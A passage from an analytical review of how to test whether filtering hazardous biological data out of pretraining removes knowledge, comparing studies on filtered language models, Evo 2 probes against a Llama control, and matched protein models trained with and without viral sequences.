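Removing too much has the opposite effect. If the never-exposed model loses ordinary biology along with the hazardous kind, it scores too low, and the exposure effect includes harmless knowledge. On the test set with web pages, only 44% of the documents the blocklist caught were relevant. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it almost unchanged at 44.8%. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not reveal.

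The replacement text also complicates the comparison. If the removed web documents were of average length, the strong filter took out about 42 billion tokens from the main phase, and the model trained on other text instead. That text can affect test scores even if it contains no true hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous papers so that they were wrong, and trained filtered models on the results. They expected WMDP scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Two models that never saw the hazardous facts could therefore score differently if their replacement text differed.

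Researchers can reduce this problem by using several replacement sets and reporting the range of exposure effects. They can also match the replacement text closely to the removed text in subject, style and difficulty, but a closer match makes the model more likely to learn some of the same material from the replacement.

### Variation between training runs and the cost of repeating them

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each filter setting, so their results do not show how much scores vary between training runs. In the invented example, suppose that probe accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Because this variation affects both the audited and the never-exposed model, it raises the 95% margin from 4.2 to about 5.9 points. Researchers could then rule out only effects above 6.9 points, about a third of the gap. More test questions would not reduce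 this part of the error. Training several never-exposed models would reduce their share of it, but the audited model's share would remain because that model is a single run.

Even several retrained models may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues repeated their study with two other types of network, the retrained models varied so much that the comparison supported no conclusion about privacy. They also calculated their margins of error by resampling people, because photographs of one person are not independent. WMDP questions that draw on the same paper or concern the same virus raise the same issue. If a model tends to know all or none of the answers in such a group, the true margin of error is wider than the formula for independent questions gives.

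Repeating the training is expensive, but it is feasible for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, as O'Brien and colleagues' work shows. One of their runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, therefore goes too far when it calls retraining models with billions of parameters computationally infeasible. But a model that needed 1,000 times as much computation would take nearly 16 million GPU-hours on the same chips, and its never-exposed counterpart would take as many again. Few developers would pay for that just for a baseline, let alone for the five runs that Chen and colleagues used.

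Developers could train pairs of smaller models and extrapolate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend studying how the effects of filtering change with scale, but their models are all the same size. Yang and Yeung add invented facts to an existing model, which takes far less compute and gives researchers both an exposed and a never-exposed model. This method can show whether a probe detects recently learned facts, but not whether a large model still has knowledge of virology from its original training. Outside auditors cannot build a matching model unless the developer discloses the training data and settings.

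### Knowledge that a model works out for itself

A model may also infer hazardous facts from harmless text. For example, two textbook facts about a virus might together imply a third that the filter was meant to keep out. If the never-exposed model can make that inference, its probe accuracy rises and the exposure effect shrinks, even though both models have the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' retrained models show how large this kind of effect can be in another field. A model that had trained on no photographs of a person still ranked another photograph of that person first in 90.3% of searches, because it had learned to recognise people in general from photographs of others. The models could recognise the deleted people even though an attacker could not tell that those people had ever been in the original data.

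This may be acceptable for a deletion request based on privacy, where the concern is whether the person's data influenced the model. With hazardous knowledge, the concern is whether the model can help someone cause harm, wherever the knowledge came from. An exposure effect near zero shows that an audited model has no more hazardous knowledge than one never trained on the hazardous text, so its safety depends on how much the never-exposed model can do. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance when the options were scored singly, which is somewhat reassuring for models of their size. A more capable model might infer more from the same filtered data, so its developer would have to test it directly for dangerous abilities as well as compare it with a never-exposed model.

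## Biological sequence models trained without viruses

Biological sequence models offer a cleaner way than language models to study what a model can infer about data it never saw. Their design is similar to that of language models, but they train on DNA or proteins, written as strings of letters. Some developers leave out viral sequences so that the released weights will be less useful to someone designing a dangerous virus. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so developers can define the excluded data more precisely than O'Brien and colleagues could with a list of technical terms.

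Two studies have probed models filtered in this way. One compared a filtered model with a text model and concluded that the filtered model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. The other compared filtered models with unfiltered copies and found that filtering was moderately effective, though further training could undo its effect.

### Evo 2 and a text model

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied the seven-billion-parameter version of the genome model Evo 2. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) from its training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

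The first probe predicted how much a mutation in a viral protein changes the virus's fitness, as measured in published experiments. Wei and colleagues pooled 14 datasets, trained a linear probe on 5,600 mutations, used another 1,400 to choose the layer, and tested the probe on 148,505. They scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. The second probe predicted how virulent influenza A strains are in mice. They fitted it on 37 examples, tested it on 332, and scored it by Pearson correlation.

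As a control, Wei and colleagues gave the same DNA strings to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and the same vector length as Evo 2, and trained the same probes on its representations. The Llama scores in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Probe | Evo 2 | Llama | Difference | Evo 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects (rank correlation) | 0.159 | 0.104 | 0.055 | 52.8% |
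| Virulence (Pearson correlation) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 77% |

Wei and colleagues concluded from the virulence result that Evo 2 had likely acquired harmful knowledge during training despite the filter. They also described the correlation for mutation effects as modest and the model's current capabilities as not readily exploitable. The percentages make the advantage look larger than it is, since a correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in virulence, and a rank correlation of 0.159 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks.

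### What a text model can control for

Llama is a reasonable control for luck and the probe's flexibility. The virulence probe had far more weights than training examples, and its reported score is the highest from any layer. Both problems affect Llama equally, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the test strains were independent, the correlation, allowing for sampling error, would be between about 0.37 and 0.54 for Evo 2 and between 0.16 and 0.36 for Llama. A different set of 37 training examples might still have given different results.

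The control is weaker against shortcuts that rely on sequence similarity. Many influenza strains are closely related, so if the model represents similar sequences similarly, a probe can predict a strain's virulence from that of a relative in the training set. In *ViroBench*, a set of tests for DNA and RNA models, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that random splits can inflate scores by putting closely related viruses in both training and test sets.

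The mutation probe may have had a similar advantage, because mutations at the same position in a protein often have similar effects. One influenza dataset covers about 19 mutations at each of 565 positions. If Wei and colleagues drew their 400 training mutations without regard to position, about half of the remaining mutations would share a position with a training mutation.

Evo 2 can exploit such similarities more easily than Llama. It processes DNA one letter at a time, while Llama's tokenizer, designed for ordinary text, cuts the string into pieces of irregular length. Evo 2 could therefore beat Llama by representing the sequence more faithfully, even if it had learned nothing about fitness or virulence.

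A classifier trained directly on the sequences, the equivalent of a text-only baseline, would be a better test of this explanation. In one *ViroBench* task, a simple recurrent network trained only on the labelled sequences outperformed a classifier trained on the representations of the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters. The task was to sort viruses into taxonomic groups, and all the test viruses came from genera absent from the training set. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each group equal weight. The recurrent network scored 66.1 and the Evo 2 classifier scored 58.5.

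Even if Evo 2's advantage reflects real biological knowledge, the comparison with Llama cannot show where that knowledge came from. Evo 2 was trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and viruses that infect bacteria, while Llama was trained on text, so the difference between their scores includes the effect of all Evo 2's training on DNA. Llama also has a different architecture. Using an untrained copy of Evo 2 as the baseline would have removed that difference, but the copy would also have lacked all knowledge of DNA.

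### The missing exposed model

Evo 2 is itself a never-exposed model, so it should have been compared with a matching exposed model. If the mutation probe had scored 0.17 on that model, the filter would have made almost no difference to what the probe could extract, while a score of 0.45 would have meant that the filter removed most of it. Evo 2's 52.8% advantage over Llama is compatible with either result.

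Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. The mutation probe on Evo 2 did about as well as the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. But the two models differ in size, architecture and type of data, and only Evo 2's score benefited from labelled mutations, of which there were 5,600. Wei and colleagues scored ESM-2 without a probe, using the probabilities it assigns to sequences.

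The closest comparison to a model exposed to viruses was Evo 2 after further training on viral sequences. The score for its predictions of mutation effects, made without a probe, rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The mutation probe's score hardly changed, and the best virulence score rose by only 5%. Wei and colleagues interpret the mutation probe's stable score as a sign that Evo 2's representations already contained the knowledge.

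The probes may instead have depended on sequence features that have little to do with knowledge of viruses. In either case, their results barely differed between Evo 2 before exposure and Evo 2 after it, so they failed as a test of exposure. However, a short period of extra training may not have the same effect as including viruses from the start.

### Protein models trained with and without viruses

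Maiwald and colleagues trained the matched models that the Evo 2 study lacked. Their models use the ESM-2 architecture and range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on about 49.5 million protein sequences and another on the same sequences without the viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the total. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

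The probe predicted which amino acids in a protein touch. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, so two that are far apart along the chain can end up next to each other. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on one position when it processes another. For a protein with L amino acids, Maiwald and colleagues considered only pairs at least 24 positions apart, took the L pairs to which the probe gave the highest probability of touching, and calculated the share that really touch.

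They trained this probe on 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral ones of similar size. Unlike the probes Wei and colleagues trained, it had no labelled viral data to learn from, so any success on viral proteins must come from what the model has learned and from rules that hold for proteins in general.

The models also predicted the effects of mutations without a probe, using the probabilities they assign to the original and changed amino acids. The table shows how much the scores on viral proteins changed when Maiwald and colleagues left out the viral training data.

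| Parameters | Contact probe, change in precision (points) | Mutation effects without a probe, change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | No material loss | +0.001 |
| 35 million | No material loss | −0.002 |
| 150 million | −1.58 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | −1.70 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | −2.80 | −0.124 |

The exposure effect for the contact probe is therefore at most 2.80 points. Maiwald and colleagues show the precisions only in graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the probe's success depended on viral training data. A loss of 2.80 points would be 7% of the exposed model's precision if that precision were 40%, and 28% if it were 10%.

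With so many test proteins, the sampling error is small, and the losses at the three largest sizes are highly significant. But the significance tests account for variation between proteins, not between training runs, and each model was trained only once. On non-viral proteins, leaving out viruses raised the probe's precision by 0.73 points at 650 million parameters and by 0.60 at 3 billion. These increases may be a real side effect of the filter or ordinary variation between runs. If they are variation, an auditor could easily mistake variation of this size for a substantial part of an exposure effect of 1.70 or 2.80 points.

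The contact probe would therefore be a poor test of whether another protein model had trained on viruses. Predicting mutation effects would be a better test at 3 billion parameters. The two tests measure different abilities, so this difference does not show that probes are generally less sensitive to exposure than a model's own predictions. Contacts follow largely from folding rules that all proteins share, while a mutation's effect depends more on the particular protein. To isolate the effect of probing, researchers would have to test the same ability with and without a probe on both matched models. Wei and colleagues tested mutation effects both ways but had no matched model, while Maiwald and colleagues had matched models but used the probe for a different task.

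At 8 million and 35 million parameters, filtering had no detectable effect on mutation predictions, because the unfiltered models had gained nothing measurable from the viral data. As the unfiltered models improved with size, the gap between them and the filtered models widened. A developer who trains a small matched pair to save money could therefore wrongly conclude that filtering makes no difference to a large model.

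### How a model can learn about viruses without seeing them

The filtered models also improved with size. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and by 0.071 in the filtered model. The filtered model, which had no viral training data, therefore gained 36% as much as the unfiltered one (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it gained 99% as much.

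The model trained without viruses learned partly from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. When Maiwald and colleagues also removed these relatives, the contact probe's loss at 650 million parameters grew from 1.70 to 3.60 points. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* addresses the problem of related proteins in the training data by training and testing models on groups of sequences with no detectable common ancestry, while keeping the architecture and compute fixed.

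A probe can learn to recognise viral proteins in a model trained without them. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish viral from cellular proteins, keeping similar sequences on the same side of the train-test split. Across 13 models, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.967 to 0.997, while the best classifier using only simple sequence features scored 0.883. One of the models was ESM3-open, whose developers had excluded viral sequences from its training data. Bigot and colleagues conclude that the separation does not require direct exposure to viruses.

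Part of the explanation is that viral proteins are unusual compared with the mostly cellular proteins the models were trained on. In the models studied, the main direction of variation among representations closely follows how hard a protein is for the model to predict, and viral proteins lie along it between ordinary cellular proteins and random sequences. Difficulty alone distinguished viral from cellular proteins much less well than the probes did, so the representations must also contain other differences.

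The filter may also be less complete than it seems. In *ViroBench*, AIDO.DNA-7B, a model listed as having no viral training data, scored 69.9 on the taxonomic task, compared with 75.9 for LucaVirus, which trained on a wide range of viruses. The suggested reason for AIDO.DNA-7B's score is that it could have learned from remnants of ancient viruses in the genomes of other organisms. The two models differ in much more than their exposure to viruses, so the six-point gap can't be used to estimate a filter's effect.

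Matched models can also test such explanations. Bigot and colleagues found that larger models predict retroviral proteins better, and suggested that this is because many of these proteins have cellular relatives. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the viral proteins from the training data, predictions worsened most for retroviruses. The six retrovirus datasets account for about half of the average drop in mutation scores at 3 billion parameters. Cellular relatives may help, but much of the unfiltered model's ability must have come from the viral proteins.

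For the influenza family, the drop was only 0.018 across nine datasets. The virulence probe in the Evo 2 study used only influenza, so if genome models behave similarly, a version of Evo 2 trained on viral data might have scored little higher than the filtered one. The filtered model's score would then show neither that the filter had failed to exclude influenza data nor that excluding the data had made the model less useful.

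### Exposure and usable capability

Researchers who take a probe's success as evidence of exposure get a false positive when the probe succeeds on a model that was never exposed. Someone who did not know ESM3-open's history, for example, might have concluded from its probe results that it had trained on viruses. Training records are better evidence of what the developer excluded.

The same result is a true positive if the question is what someone could do with the model, because anyone with the weights and enough labelled examples can train the same probe. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes the promise of filtering as keeping out dangerous capabilities by keeping out dangerous data. A successful probe on a filtered model can contradict that promise even when the filter has removed every sequence it was meant to.

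For claims about capability, the relevant baseline is what the same person could achieve without the filtered model. Wei and colleagues chose Llama partly to measure this, but few people would use a text model to analyse DNA if better tools were available. A simple classifier trained on the same labels, or a public protein model trained on data that includes viruses, would be a stronger baseline. If either did as well as the probe on Evo 2, Evo 2 would still have the capability, but releasing it would add little to what people could already predict.

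| Safety claim | Evidence needed | What the two studies found |
|---|---|---|
| The developer kept viral data out of training | Training records and a search for relatives and remnants | Neither probe can establish this |
| Keeping it out made the model less capable | Matched models trained with and without the data | Maiwald and colleagues found losses on viral proteins, mostly in larger models |
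| The model cannot usefully predict properties of viruses | The best score a user could reach, and a threshold for harm | Wei and colleagues found modest but real predictive ability |
| Releasing the model adds little to existing tools | The best alternatives, given the same labels | Wei and colleagues found an advantage over Llama but not over ESM-2 |

The second and third claims can easily be confused. In one experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models with 3 billion parameters on labelled mutations, then tested them on 18 other viral datasets. The filter in this case had also removed relatives of viral proteins. (The scores for the unfiltered model follow from the reported gaps.)

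| Labelled examples | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.257 | 0.116 |
| Non-viral proteins only | 0.214 | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Viral and non-viral proteins | 0.236 | 0.299 | 0.063 |

After training with labels from non-viral proteins alone, the filtered model made up 63% of its original disadvantage. The unfiltered model improved too, so the gap between them shrank by only about a fifth, to 0.091. This remaining gap shows whether filtering still has an effect after both models get the same training. The filtered model's own score, which rose by about half without any viral labels, is the relevant measure of what a user could do with it.

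Labels from viral proteins narrowed the gap further, to 0.063, which was no longer statistically significant. This experiment changed the models, so it is not a probing result, but it suggests that tests that rely on viral labels, as the Evo 2 probes did, may understate how much a filter has removed.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that their tests measure capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. Without one, a developer can show that filtering made a model worse at predicting viral properties but cannot say how low the score must be for the model to be safe to release.
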